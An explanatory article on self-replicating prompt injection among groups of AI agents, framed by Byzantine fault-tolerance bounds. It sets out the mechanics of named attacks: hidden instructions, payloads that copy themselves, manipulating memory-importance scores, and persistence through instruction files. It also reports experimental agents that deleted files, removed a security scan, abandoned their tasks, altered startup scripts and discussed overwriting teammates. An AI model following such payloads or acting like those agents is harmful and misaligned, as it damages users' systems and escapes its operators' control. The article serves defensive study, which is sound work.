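# Spreading faults in groups of AI agents: prompt infection and mobile adversary models

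## Language-model agents, injected instructions and the bound on faulty members

A group of AI agents is a set of language models that work on a task together and read each other's messages and files. An attacker who gets one of them to read a piece of text can sometimes make it follow instructions that its owner never gave, and the other agents then read output that serves the attacker. Computer scientists had a theory of groups with treacherous members long before language models existed. Its central result, from 1980, gives the size a group needs for its honest members to agree when f other members misbehave.

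### Agents, context and persistent state

A language model takes a stretch of text and continues it one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are ordinary programs the model can call to do things like search a folder, run code or send a message. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents in nearly the same way, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn, the model reads all the text it has been given and writes a request to use a tool. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads on its next turn.

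A model's context is the text it has as input at a given moment. It holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the messages so far, and any documents and tool results the agent has pulled in. A context has a maximum size, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills, so developers keep clearing it. In compaction, the model summarises the conversation and a new context starts from the summary. An agent can also write notes to a file while it works and read them back after a reset. Claude kept tallies this way over thousands of game steps while playing Pokémon. Some files enter the context without the agent requesting them. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads an instruction file at the start.

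An agent's persistent state is whatever it reads again after its context is cleared, such as memory files, instruction files and stored documents.

In some groups of agents, a lead agent hands a piece of research to a sub-agent with an empty context. The sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Other groups ask every member the same question and then vote or debate. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) gives better answers and no single point of failure as the usual reasons for this, but notes that one malicious member can worsen the answers or stall the debate. In both kinds of group, text that one agent wrote ends up in another agent's context, next to the developer's instructions.

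### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the job requirements, and the software then pastes in the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it is following an instruction from someone with no access to the system.

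The comparison in the title is with SQL injection, a much older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database engine never interprets it as one. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's request, the CV and the hidden line as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them.

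Developers can train a model to give priority to the real instructions, or mark outside text as data. David C grants that such measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability. This is an experienced engineer's unproven judgement. Based on it, he advises using ordinary code to limit what the agent can do, so that an agent handling a stranger's email has no more privileges than the stranger.

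An agent in a group can at least give other agents text to read, and this privilege is hard to remove because the group is useless without it. Injected text may even include an instruction to pass it on.

### Byzantine faults and agreement

Designers of distributed systems first decide what a faulty member might do. In the mildest common model, it crashes and stops sending messages. A member with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including send different messages to different members. Aspnes (2026), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, adds that this covers faulty members that collude under a single adversary. An agent following an attacker's instructions fits the Byzantine description well, since it still runs and writes fluent messages, and can tell one agent that a document is safe and another that it is not.

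The theory starts with *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). Majority voting among three processors can fail when one is faulty, because the faulty one can send different votes to the two good ones, which then don't count the same votes. According to Lamport's note on the paper, engineers had until then generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The intuition was that two good processors would outvote a bad one.

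Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), turned this into a story. (Lamport recalls in a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that the generals were at first Albanian, until a colleague reminded him that there were Albanians outside Albania.) Generals camped around a city communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution has to meet two conditions:

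- IC1: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Any member that reports something to the rest, such as its own vote or a figure from a file that only it can open, is the commander for that message. Once every member has reported in this way, the loyal ones have identical lists of reports and can all apply the same majority rule.

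### Why three members cannot tolerate one traitor

In an example with a commander and two lieutenants, the only orders are "attack" and "retreat". Lieutenant 1 receives an order from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 then reports his own order to Lieutenant 1.

| Who is the traitor | What the commander tells Lieutenant 1 | What Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenant 2 | "attack" | "he said retreat" |
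| The commander | "attack" | "he said retreat" |

When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal, so IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. When the commander is the traitor, he sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. In the second case, Lieutenant 2 hears "retreat" from the commander and "he said attack" from Lieutenant 1, so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, which breaks IC1.

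Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of this kind of informal argument. Aspnes points out that it doesn't prove the traitor can always find the right lies, whatever protocol the others use. His notes fill this gap with a proof from Fischer, Lynch and Merritt's *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (1986).

Suppose a protocol for three members, A, B and C, tolerates one traitor. Each member starts with a value, 0 or 1. The honest members must all decide on the same value, and if they all started with the same value, they must decide on that one. We can arrange two copies of each member in a ring, in the order A0, B0, C0, A1, B1, C1, where the digit is the copy's starting value. Each copy runs its code unchanged and exchanges messages only with its two neighbours.

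Nobody in the ring is faulty, but A0 and B0 receive exactly the messages they would receive in a three-member run where A and B both start with 0 and C is a traitor. The traitor could simulate the other four copies, then send A what C1 sends and B what C0 sends. The protocol must work in that run, so A0 and B0 both decide 0. The same argument applied to B0 and C0 shows that C0 decides 0, and applied to A1 and B1 it shows that A1 decides 1. C0 and A1 are also neighbours, and their messages match a three-member run where B is the traitor. The two honest members must agree in that run, but C0 decides 0 and A1 decides 1, so no such protocol exists.

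The three-member result extends to larger groups. If a protocol let 30 members tolerate 10 traitors, three members could run it by simulating ten each. A single traitor among the three would control ten of the thirty simulated members, so the three could tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. The number of members, n, must therefore exceed 3f, where f is the largest number that may be faulty.

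The problem can be solved with four members and one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what he heard to the other two, and each takes the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants are all loyal and relay honestly, so they all hold the same three values and reach the same result.

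If signatures prevent anyone from forging an order, a lieutenant cannot invent one, and a commander who signs two different orders can be identified as a traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is then possible with any number of traitors, provided that members can tell when a message is missing. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that members can't tell this on a network where messages may be arbitrarily late, so the minimum goes back to 3f + 1 members even with signatures. A signature also proves only which agent sent a message, and an agent that follows injected text still produces valid signatures.

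### A group of 31, and where f comes from

The running example is a group of 31 agents that must agree whether to approve or refuse each request. Every agent can message every other, and each has its own context and memory file. The journal version of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* gives the largest number of faulty members, f, that a group of n can tolerate as (n − 1)/3, rounded down, which is 10 for 31 agents. Tolerating 11 would take a group of 34. The limit of 10 assumes that the same agents, ten or fewer, are faulty throughout the run.

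The 1999 protocol's arithmetic fits this group exactly. Ten agents may be faulty and never answer, so the group must be able to proceed on 21 replies. But the ten silent agents may be honest and merely slow, in which case the 21 replies include ten from faulty agents and eleven from honest ones. A client (whoever sent the request) accepts a result once eleven agents have returned it, since at most ten can be lying.

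This procedure never counts the faulty agents. The designer chose f = 10 in advance, and the protocol uses that number to set how many matching replies are enough. If eleven agents were faulty and returned the same false result, the client would accept it, and no step in the protocol would detect the error. The proof shows that the honest members agree if at most f members are faulty. The proof assumes this bound, just as it assumes that nobody can forge a signature, so someone has to establish by other means that the bound holds.

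Engineers of safety-critical systems have a name for how far one can trust such a premise. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, lists "at most k processes fail" among a system's hypotheses and defines assumption coverage as the likelihood that a hypothesis holds in the real system. With X for the hypotheses, his formula is:

Pr(system works) = Pr(system works, given X) × Pr(X holds) + ε

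The remainder ε accounts for runs that turn out well even though X fails. Even if a flawless proof makes the first factor 1, the system's dependability cannot be much higher than the probability that X holds. Kopetz (2004) concludes that a design also needs a strategy for when the hypothesis does not hold.

The chance that more than ten of the 31 agents are faulty depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, that chance is about 1 in 8,000. If instead a single shared cause has a 10% chance of making them all faulty, and otherwise none are, it is 1 in 10, although each agent is individually just as reliable. Castro and Liskov explicitly assume independent failures, and say that making this assumption hold under attack requires different software implementations, operating systems, root passwords and administrators. Thirty-one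 copies of one language model with the same instructions have little of this diversity.

The bound also depends on the kind of fault assumed. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes majority voting among agents for business use, treats a model's errors as crash faults on the grounds that they are incorrect but not adversarial. That lowers the requirement to 2f + 1, so 31 agents would tolerate 15 faulty ones. This works when one trusted program collects all the answers, because sixteen correct answers outvote fifteen wrong ones. It gives no protection against an agent that sends conflicting messages to different members, which is what an attacker would have it do.

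Experiments sometimes seem to beat the bound. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents often held up with more than a third of their members malicious, and on a set of school mathematics problems with six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers every possible behaviour of the malicious members, because the experiments tested only the behaviours that their designers built. An honest agent can also work out the answer to a mathematics problem for itself, which makes the others' lies easier to discard. It couldn't do that if the question were about the contents of a file that only one other agent can open.

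All these guarantees, whether they require 2f + 1 or 3f + 1 members, assume a fixed set of faulty members. A later branch of the theory allows faults to move between members but still limits how many are faulty at a time. In the group of 31, each agent reads what the other thirty write, and any of them may follow an instruction it finds there. What happens to the guarantee if one faulty agent can make others faulty?

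## How an injected instruction spreads from agent to agent

One faulty agent makes another faulty by writing something that the second agent reads and obeys. If the same text also gets the second agent to do this to a third, the attacker has to succeed from outside only once. The payload is the text of the injected instruction, including any part that tells the agent to pass it on. It spreads in four steps:

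1. Exposure: the payload enters an agent's context, in a message, a file or a search result.
2. Adoption: the model treats the payload as an instruction and starts to follow it.
3. Carrying out the task: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as voting a certain way or sending a file somewhere.
4. Passing it on: the agent writes the payload, or enough of it to work, where another agent will read it.

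An agent that has only read the payload is exposed. It is infected if it follows the payload and will pass it on the next time it writes something others read. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry that covers only the copying. In the version on PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* page, the attacker designs an injection so that the model reproduces it in its output, typically along with other malicious instructions.

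### Compromised but not contagious

Suppose agent 7 in the group of 31 opens a PDF that a supplier attached to a request. The PDF contains a hidden instruction to vote for approval, and agent 7 obeys it. The other thirty agents receive its vote and may give it some weight, but the vote contains no instruction, so it doesn't compromise them. Agent 7 counts as one Byzantine fault, and the group tolerates ten. To control eleven votes, the attacker has to get eleven agents to open the PDF and obey it.

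Now suppose the PDF has a second hidden line with an instruction to quote the whole note in the next message to the group. When Agent 7 obeys, its message exposes the other thirty agents to the note. If ten of them also obey, eleven agents are faulty after one round of messages, and the attacker has sent only one document.

A payload can also travel a fixed number of hops. If the hidden line tells agent 7 to order agent 8 to approve, agent 8 may obey, but it has no instruction to pass the order to agent 9. The attacker could nest several orders inside one another, but each hop uses one up, so the attacker has to know the number of hops in advance. An instruction to reproduce the full payload removes this limit.

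An agent can expose others to an injected instruction without being infected itself. If agent 20 notices the hidden line and quotes it to warn the group, the warning puts that line into the contexts of thirty agents.

### Prompt Infection

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, made the first detailed study of a text payload that spreads through a group of cooperating agents. Their payload has four components (they reserve the word "payload" for the second):

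- Prompt hijacking gets the model to drop its original instructions.
- The task section assigns work to agents according to their roles and tools.
- The data section is a shared note that agents add to as the text moves along.
- Self-replication gets the agent to output the whole text, so that the next agent reads it.

Their data theft example uses all four. An agent that reads web pages opens a poisoned document and outputs the payload. The next agent manages a database, so it follows the instructions meant for database agents and adds internal records to the data section. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the records to the attacker's server. The database agent didn't need a way to send the records out, because the payload carried them to an agent that had one.

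In scams and similar attacks, the payload includes an instruction for the last agent in the chain not to repeat the injected text, so the user sees an otherwise ordinary answer containing, for example, a malicious link.

Lee and Tiwari tested this on pipelines in which one agent reads emails, PDFs or web pages and passes its result to agents with roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers combined 120 user instructions with attack phrases for scams, manipulated content and malware to make 360 pairs. They counted these attacks as successful if the last agent gave the malicious output without revealing the payload. Data theft succeeded only if at least three agents with different roles each did their part. The malicious documents existed only inside the simulation.

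For comparison, Lee and Tiwari also tested a version that did not replicate itself. The first agent was instructed to say "perform A", so the second agent received an order to perform A but not to repeat it. They ran both versions with a shared history, where every agent reads all earlier messages, and with a partial history, where each agent reads only some of them.

When agents shared a history, self-replication raised the success rate of scams, malware and manipulated content by 13.92% for GPT-4o and 209% for GPT-3.5. In data theft with more than three agents, prompts that did not self-replicate did better, by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to replication making a complicated task harder. Replication also adds little to data theft in this setting, because every agent can already see the first agent's output in the shared history.

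When agents had only a partial history, the self-replicating attack succeeded about 20% less often, because one agent that doesn't comply breaks the chain. If each agent complied 90% of the time, five in a row would comply only 59% of the time. The non-replicating version struggled to get past two agents, so it couldn't steal data.

### What the "attack ignored" figures measure

Lee and Tiwari also sorted the failed attacks by cause. In some, the model ignored the attack, so adoption failed. In others, it applied the user's request to the payload, for instance by summarising it. In others still, it did nothing or hit an error. In a "deformed infection", the agent failed at the last step, reproducing only part of the text.

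Lee and Tiwari write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks and 54% of the others, while GPT-3.5 ignored 9% and 20%. These are probably shares of the failed attacks, not of all attacks as the wording implies, because they come from a breakdown of reasons for failure. If GPT-4o had ignored 66% of all self-replicating attacks, at most 34% could have succeeded. GPT-3.5's success rate would have been lower still, since Lee and Tiwari found it harder to infect overall. Yet they also report that nearly all attacks succeeded even with some defences in place.

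The breakdown covers only failed attacks, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o is better at recognising injections. If, hypothetically, 10 attacks in 100 failed on GPT-4o and 80 in 100 failed on GPT-3.5, each model would have ignored about seven. The breakdown does show that when an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the injection, whereas GPT-3.5 had more often tried to follow it and made mistakes. An attacker who needs accurate copies of the injection is better off with the more capable model.

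### A town of agents

A pipeline has a fixed order, so Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, met in random pairs and talked. They infected one agent at the start by overwriting its instructions. The agents didn't share memories, so the payload could spread only through conversation.

| Agents in the town | Turns until every agent was infected | Fewest turns possible if infections at most double each turn |
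| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 40 | 9.7 | 6 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 6 |

The paper gives ratios of turns to agents for the three largest towns, and the table converts these ratios. The last column assumes that each agent meets one other agent per turn.

The number of infected agents grew almost exponentially at first, then levelled off as infected agents increasingly met others that already had the payload. This pattern is called logistic growth. Lee and Tiwari conclude that infection becomes more efficient in larger groups, because the number of turns per agent falls. But that number will always fall in a process that starts by doubling, since going from 10 agents to 50 needs only two or three more doublings. The bigger towns still took longer in total, and the gap between the observed time and the fastest possible time grew.

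The spread also depended on memory. Before each conversation, the software retrieved three of the agent's memories, ranked by importance, relevance and how recently they had been used. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the payload an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns because the software retrieved more important memories instead. Lee and Tiwari then added a sentence to the payload telling the rating model to give it the top score. The average rose to 10.00, and the infection spread throughout the town. Each retrieval also made the memory count as recently used, which raised its ranking the next time.

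The model's weights were the same in both runs. A citizen was infected only while the software kept putting the payload back into its context, so infection depends on what the agent reads. Whether the infection returns after someone clears the context therefore depends on whether the payload is in the agent's persistent state.

Lee and Tiwari also tested defences. LLM Tagging puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell it didn't come from the user. By itself, this reduced the success rate by only 5%. Marking, which inserts a special symbol to separate user text from agent text, stopped every attack until they wrote a payload that got around it, after which 76% succeeded. Using the two together blocked all the attacks, but these were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated attacks can bypass such defences.

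### Copying by software and copying by the model

Some months before *Prompt Infection*, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published a self-replicating payload for email assistants. They called it Morris II after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disrupted the internet in 1988. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that they tested it on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and LLaVA, an open-source model.

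The Morris II worm spreads through a retrieval store, a database from which software picks relevant texts and adds them to a model's context. The attacker emails a payload to someone whose assistant keeps messages in such a store. Later, when the assistant drafts a reply to someone else, the software may retrieve the poisoned email and give it to the model. The model follows the payload and copies both the payload and private data from the user's emails into the reply. If the recipient's assistant also uses a retrieval store, the process can repeat.

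A second version encodes the payload in an image. The model only has to forward the message, and the mail software sends an exact copy of the image.

The researchers tested Morris II in a laboratory. IBM's *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진*, the Korean edition of Elgan's article, notes that nobody had found it in the wild and that the researchers didn't test it on publicly available email assistants. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which cites a 2025 version of their work, uses the word "worm" for a program that carries its own language model and works out how to break into each new machine. Morris II is instead a piece of content that other people's models read.

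Either software or the model can copy a payload. Software copies it when a shared history shows every agent the same message, when a store retrieves an old email, or when a mail program forwards an attachment. The model copies it by writing it out in its answer. Many attacks use both. The text version of Morris II, for example, needs the store to retrieve the payload and the model to write it into the reply.

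When software copies the injected instruction, the copies are exact, and training the model to refuse repetition will not prevent them. Engineers can prevent them with ordinary code, for example by not showing every message to every agent. A model's copies can contain errors, and the model can refuse to make them. But a model can put the payload into any channel it has permission to write to, including ones the system's designer did not consider a route between agents.

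If all 31 agents read the same history, one poisoned document reaches all of them at once, and the number of faulty agents could exceed the bound of ten. The assumption of independent failures is least accurate when failures share a single cause like this. If the model has to copy the instruction, infection takes several rounds, and someone may notice before more than ten agents are infected.

Programming agents create many opportunities for both kinds of copying, because developers clone each other's repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes *AgentHopper*, a demonstration attack that used repositories to persist and to spread between programming assistants. Researchers have kept building such attacks in controlled settings, as in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026).

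### A worm in Word documents

In July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy described a self-replicating payload for Copilot for Word, Microsoft's assistant for drafting and editing documents. According to Joos (*A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, 2026), the attacker writes the instructions in tiny white letters on a white page. A person can't see them, but the software strips out colour and font size before it passes the text to the model, so the model reads the instructions like any other text.

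A user then chooses the document as source material for a new one. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* describes two instructions, one that alters figures and one that has Copilot copy the payload into the output. Måløy, quoted in Willison's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), calls the resulting document a new carrier. If someone uses it in another Copilot task, the instructions can take effect again "even without the attacker's original document being present".

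The worm follows all four steps, but its payload stays in documents between infections. Each Copilot session starts without the payload and becomes infected when it reads a document that contains it. People move these documents around, so the worm can travel only as fast as they reuse them. But people regularly send documents to other departments and companies, and a map of which agents can message each other would not show that route.

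Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, according to Joos, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings 144 days after his report, with no fix in place, but withheld the payload's text. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the attack survived an upgrade of the underlying model.

This is stronger evidence than Morris II in one respect, because the copying happened in a commercial product and the product's maker confirmed it. But it is one researcher's demonstration, and it doesn't show how often Copilot would comply in ordinary use or how many documents the payload would reach.

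### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The injections came from work with GPT-Red, an internal model that looks for prompt injections effective against other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI trains GPT-Red and a set of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their original task.

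CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), which quotes the post at length, reports that the attacking model pursued self-replication because OpenAI added it as a goal. The injection had to get the target to repeat the injection in a public output channel. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to 27 June.

In the simplest case, a user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer and arrange a session. The email contains a note saying that replies should be in Spanish and should quote the entire email at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complies, so its reply contains the note as well. Nothing in the note mentions attacks, other agents or copying itself, and quoting an email in a reply is normal. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would have little to catch. (The task here is only a change of language,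 but a harmful task could travel in the same way.)

Other cases did more damage within the simulation. A fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then write the attack into a file. A fake compaction note, posing as a summary of an agent's earlier work, led the agent to remove a security scan from a build script. In a case involving Slack, a series of messages gradually led an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

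In the email and file cases, the target was a research model derived from GPT-5.4-mini, and the attacker was another model in that family. The Slack case used GPT-5.5 as both attacker and target.

OpenAI simulated all the tool calls, so no email went out and no real folder disappeared. It reports no sign of such injections in real security incidents. Cross also points out that the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents doing so. OpenAI therefore demonstrated exposure, adoption, the task and one act of passing the injection on. It is reasonable to guess that a second agent would obey the copy, since the first obeyed the original, but these examples don't test that.

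OpenAI's response is to include self-replication among GPT-Red's goals, so that future models see such attacks in training.

### How much newer models resist

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions since GPT-4o. In a replicated set of test scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Help Net Security reports that a technique from an early version of GPT-Red, a fake record of the model's own reasoning, worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. GPT-Red's direct injections (ones in the prompt itself) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. On several tests with injections in web pages and developer tools, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 97% of the time.

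OpenAI made these measurements itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so it could do worse against attacks from other sources. Resistance also varies between products. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) mentions a test in which ten of eleven popular coding agents were vulnerable, in at least some scenarios, to instructions planted in project files.

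As a rough estimate, suppose one infected agent in the group of 31 sends the payload to the other thirty. If each has a 0.05% chance of adopting it, one message causes an average of 0.015 new infections. At 3%, the average is 0.9. Both numbers are probably too high for a single message, because infection also requires the reader to pass the payload on, and neither test measured that. But an infected agent may send many messages before anyone cleans it.

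The average also doesn't show how the infections are distributed. If all 31 agents run the same model with the same instructions, a payload that works on one of them has a good chance of working on the rest. An average of 0.015 could mean that one payload in 2,000 infects all thirty other agents and the rest infect none. The bound of ten would then hold in nearly every run, but in the run with the successful payload, the number of faulty agents would go from one to 31 in a single round of messages.

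## What stays corrupted after the attacker has gone

Suppose the operator of the 31 agents finds the poisoned PDF, blocks the supplier who sent it and restarts every agent. A restart clears an agent's context and starts a new session with the same model and files. Whether the group is healthy afterwards depends on what the infected agents saved before the restart. Residual corruption is the damage left in an agent's persistent state after the attacker has stopped acting on it.

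### What a restart removes

| Where the corruption is | What a restart does to it | How it takes effect again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current context | Deletes it | It doesn't, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
| Memory files | Nothing | The agent opens the file, or software retrieves part of it |
| Files that software loads into the system prompt | Nothing | Automatically, when the next session starts |
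| Shared documents | Nothing | Any agent opens the document, including one that was never infected |
| Changes outside the agent, such as altered scripts and stolen passwords | Nothing | The script runs or the attacker logs in, and no agent has to read anything |

The system prompt is the block of standing instructions at the start of an agent's context. In many agent programs, part of it comes from text files that the agent can edit to adapt to its owner.

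A restart removes only corruption in the current context, and only if the software actually clears that context. Compaction isn't enough, because the model may copy the payload into its summary. A stolen password works until someone changes it, however often the operator restarts the agent that leaked it.

### A team of six programming agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured what infected agents leave behind in two settings. They use "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. Their payloads mostly work by persuasion, so the second agent has to accept the idea and choose to write it down.

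In the first setting, six agents work on a programming project for 30 turns each. They share a folder, take tasks from a queue and send each other private messages. The researchers infect one agent by putting the payload in its system prompt, and let it only send messages. The other five start clean, and each keeps a memory file that it would pass to its next session. At the end, the software warns each clean agent that its context is about to be wiped and gives it one more turn to write in the file. A language model then scores the file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it promotes the payload's idea, and only a 3 counts as an infection.

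The payloads promoted whale welfare, AI welfare, world dominance by one country, or AI rule over humans. The researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the payloads over about nine generations and kept the versions that infected the most agents.

The two welfare payloads spread in nearly all the models tested. The AI-rule payload infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In another layout, the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass the idea to the rest. Few agents adopted the idea there, because it usually failed to spread beyond that teammate.

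Some agents infected with the AI-rule payload stopped their assigned work. They wrote manifestos into the shared folder, along with programs that inserted the text into other files. They also added lines to a startup script that runs whenever someone opens a terminal. A restart would not have removed any of these files or scripts. In one trial out of 20, an agent sent a request to the settings service of the cloud machine it ran on. Infected agents often discussed isolating or overwriting teammates that had not joined. The first infected agent kept sending messages throughout, so this setting doesn't show whether the infection would have lasted without it.

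### A chain of agents with wiped contexts

The second setting removes that support. Each agent has its own isolated computer with an empty memory file and a SOUL.md file, whose text the software adds to the system prompt. This layout comes from OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running a personal agent. Two agents meet, take ten turns each and may exchange messages. The software then wipes their contexts. If the second agent's files contain the payload, along with instructions likely to make the agent spread it, the researchers count that agent as infected and have it meet new, clean agents. Each round of meetings is a hop.

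Papadopoulos and colleagues fix the number of meetings per hop so they can estimate the chance of infection at each hop without simulating an ever larger population. If that chance is p, an infection grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others.

Most of these tests used payloads that called for an action instead of a belief. The four actions were creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, altering a version-control tool so that it marked the user's files, deleting files from the user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. After a small drop at the second hop, infection rates stayed roughly constant. They depended heavily on where the spreading agent had stored the payload:

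| Where the spreader's payload was | Share of attempts | Target became infected | Spreader failed to spread it | Target resisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers | (first agent only) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, written by the agent itself | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

When the payload was only in other files, the agent usually didn't mention it to the next agent, because it had to open the file first and even then often overlooked or dismissed the instruction to spread. Excluding meetings in which the spreader failed to pass the payload on, the target became infected 71% of the time when the payload was in SOUL.md and 55% of the time when it was elsewhere. Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from these failures by the spreader. By the 1/p rule, an infection held in SOUL.md grows if each agent meets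 two others, while one held in other files needs about six meetings.

### Instruction files that reinfect the agent

In that experiment the researchers built the agents' software themselves, to keep meetings short. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm* (earlier called *ClawWorm*), attacked unmodified OpenClaw on an isolated network. Their payload gets the victim to add two entries to AGENTS.md, a file of operating rules that the software loads into the system prompt at every start. The first entry, in the list of steps for starting a session, makes the attacker's task run after each restart. The second is a general rule about replying to messages, which causes the agent to pass on the payload during ordinary conversation.

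The researchers tested five models, three ways of delivering the payload and three tasks for it to carry out, with 50 trials of each combination, for a total of 2,250. A trial succeeded only if the payload got into the file, ran after a restart and went out again in a later conversation. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Delivery through a skill, an add-on package of instructions that agents can install, succeeded 82% of the time. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight turns, and the repeat attempts raised the success rate by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

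Zhang and colleagues then restarted infected agents five times in a row. The payload was still in the file after the fifth restart in all 90 trials, though this is compatible with a true removal rate of about 3%. The result may also be specific to Minimax-M2.5, the study's default and most compliant model.

The payload's task ran after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the payload had arrived. An operator who saw nothing unusual in one session after a restart could therefore still have an agent with a corrupted file.

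Software also automatically loads files other than the instruction file. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes attacks through task files that the software reads on a schedule to check whether an agent has work to do. If an infected agent writes the payload into such a file, the next scheduled check puts it back into the context, and the agent may then send it to a shared channel. Nobody has to do anything after the first message. The paper reports chains of three infected agents in each of three agent programs, and one chain that crossed between programs. It doesn't name the programs while their developers work on fixes.

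It also reports that models obeyed payloads more often when the software presented the file's text as a request from the user than when it put the text into the system prompt. This is consistent with SOUL.md's advantage in the chain experiment, because the other files were loaded automatically in the scheduled checks but not in that experiment. Both results fit the idea that automatic loading matters most. The scheduled-check result is weaker evidence, since the paper describes compliance only as "high" or "lower" and gives no number of trials. Its comparison of models covers only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both of which obeyed every time.

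### How the content changes as it spreads

An infection can survive after its message has changed beyond recognition. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed the payloads that promoted beliefs along chains of up to ten hops and asked the infected agents about their views. In some chains the belief faded although the infection rate didn't fall. One payload about AI dominance over humans gradually became advice to be resourceful and direct, which the default SOUL.md already recommends. Another, about American dominance, became a statement that the agents depended on Linux and a certain type of processor.

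There were two causes. Agents were reluctant to overwrite SOUL.md, so the payload merged with the text already there. They also retold the idea in their own words, and each retelling tended to make it more acceptable to the next agent. The payloads that kept their content best included instructions to copy the text word for word.

All four action payloads contained such instructions, and all four were still spreading after 20 hops. Some copies had changed despite the instructions. In tests of 50 meetings per version, some later versions of two payloads infected more agents than the originals. The changes included a softer tone and a note naming an agent that had supposedly vouched for the text. The setup was quite artificial, because the researchers wiped all files except SOUL.md between these hops to make the copies easy to compare.

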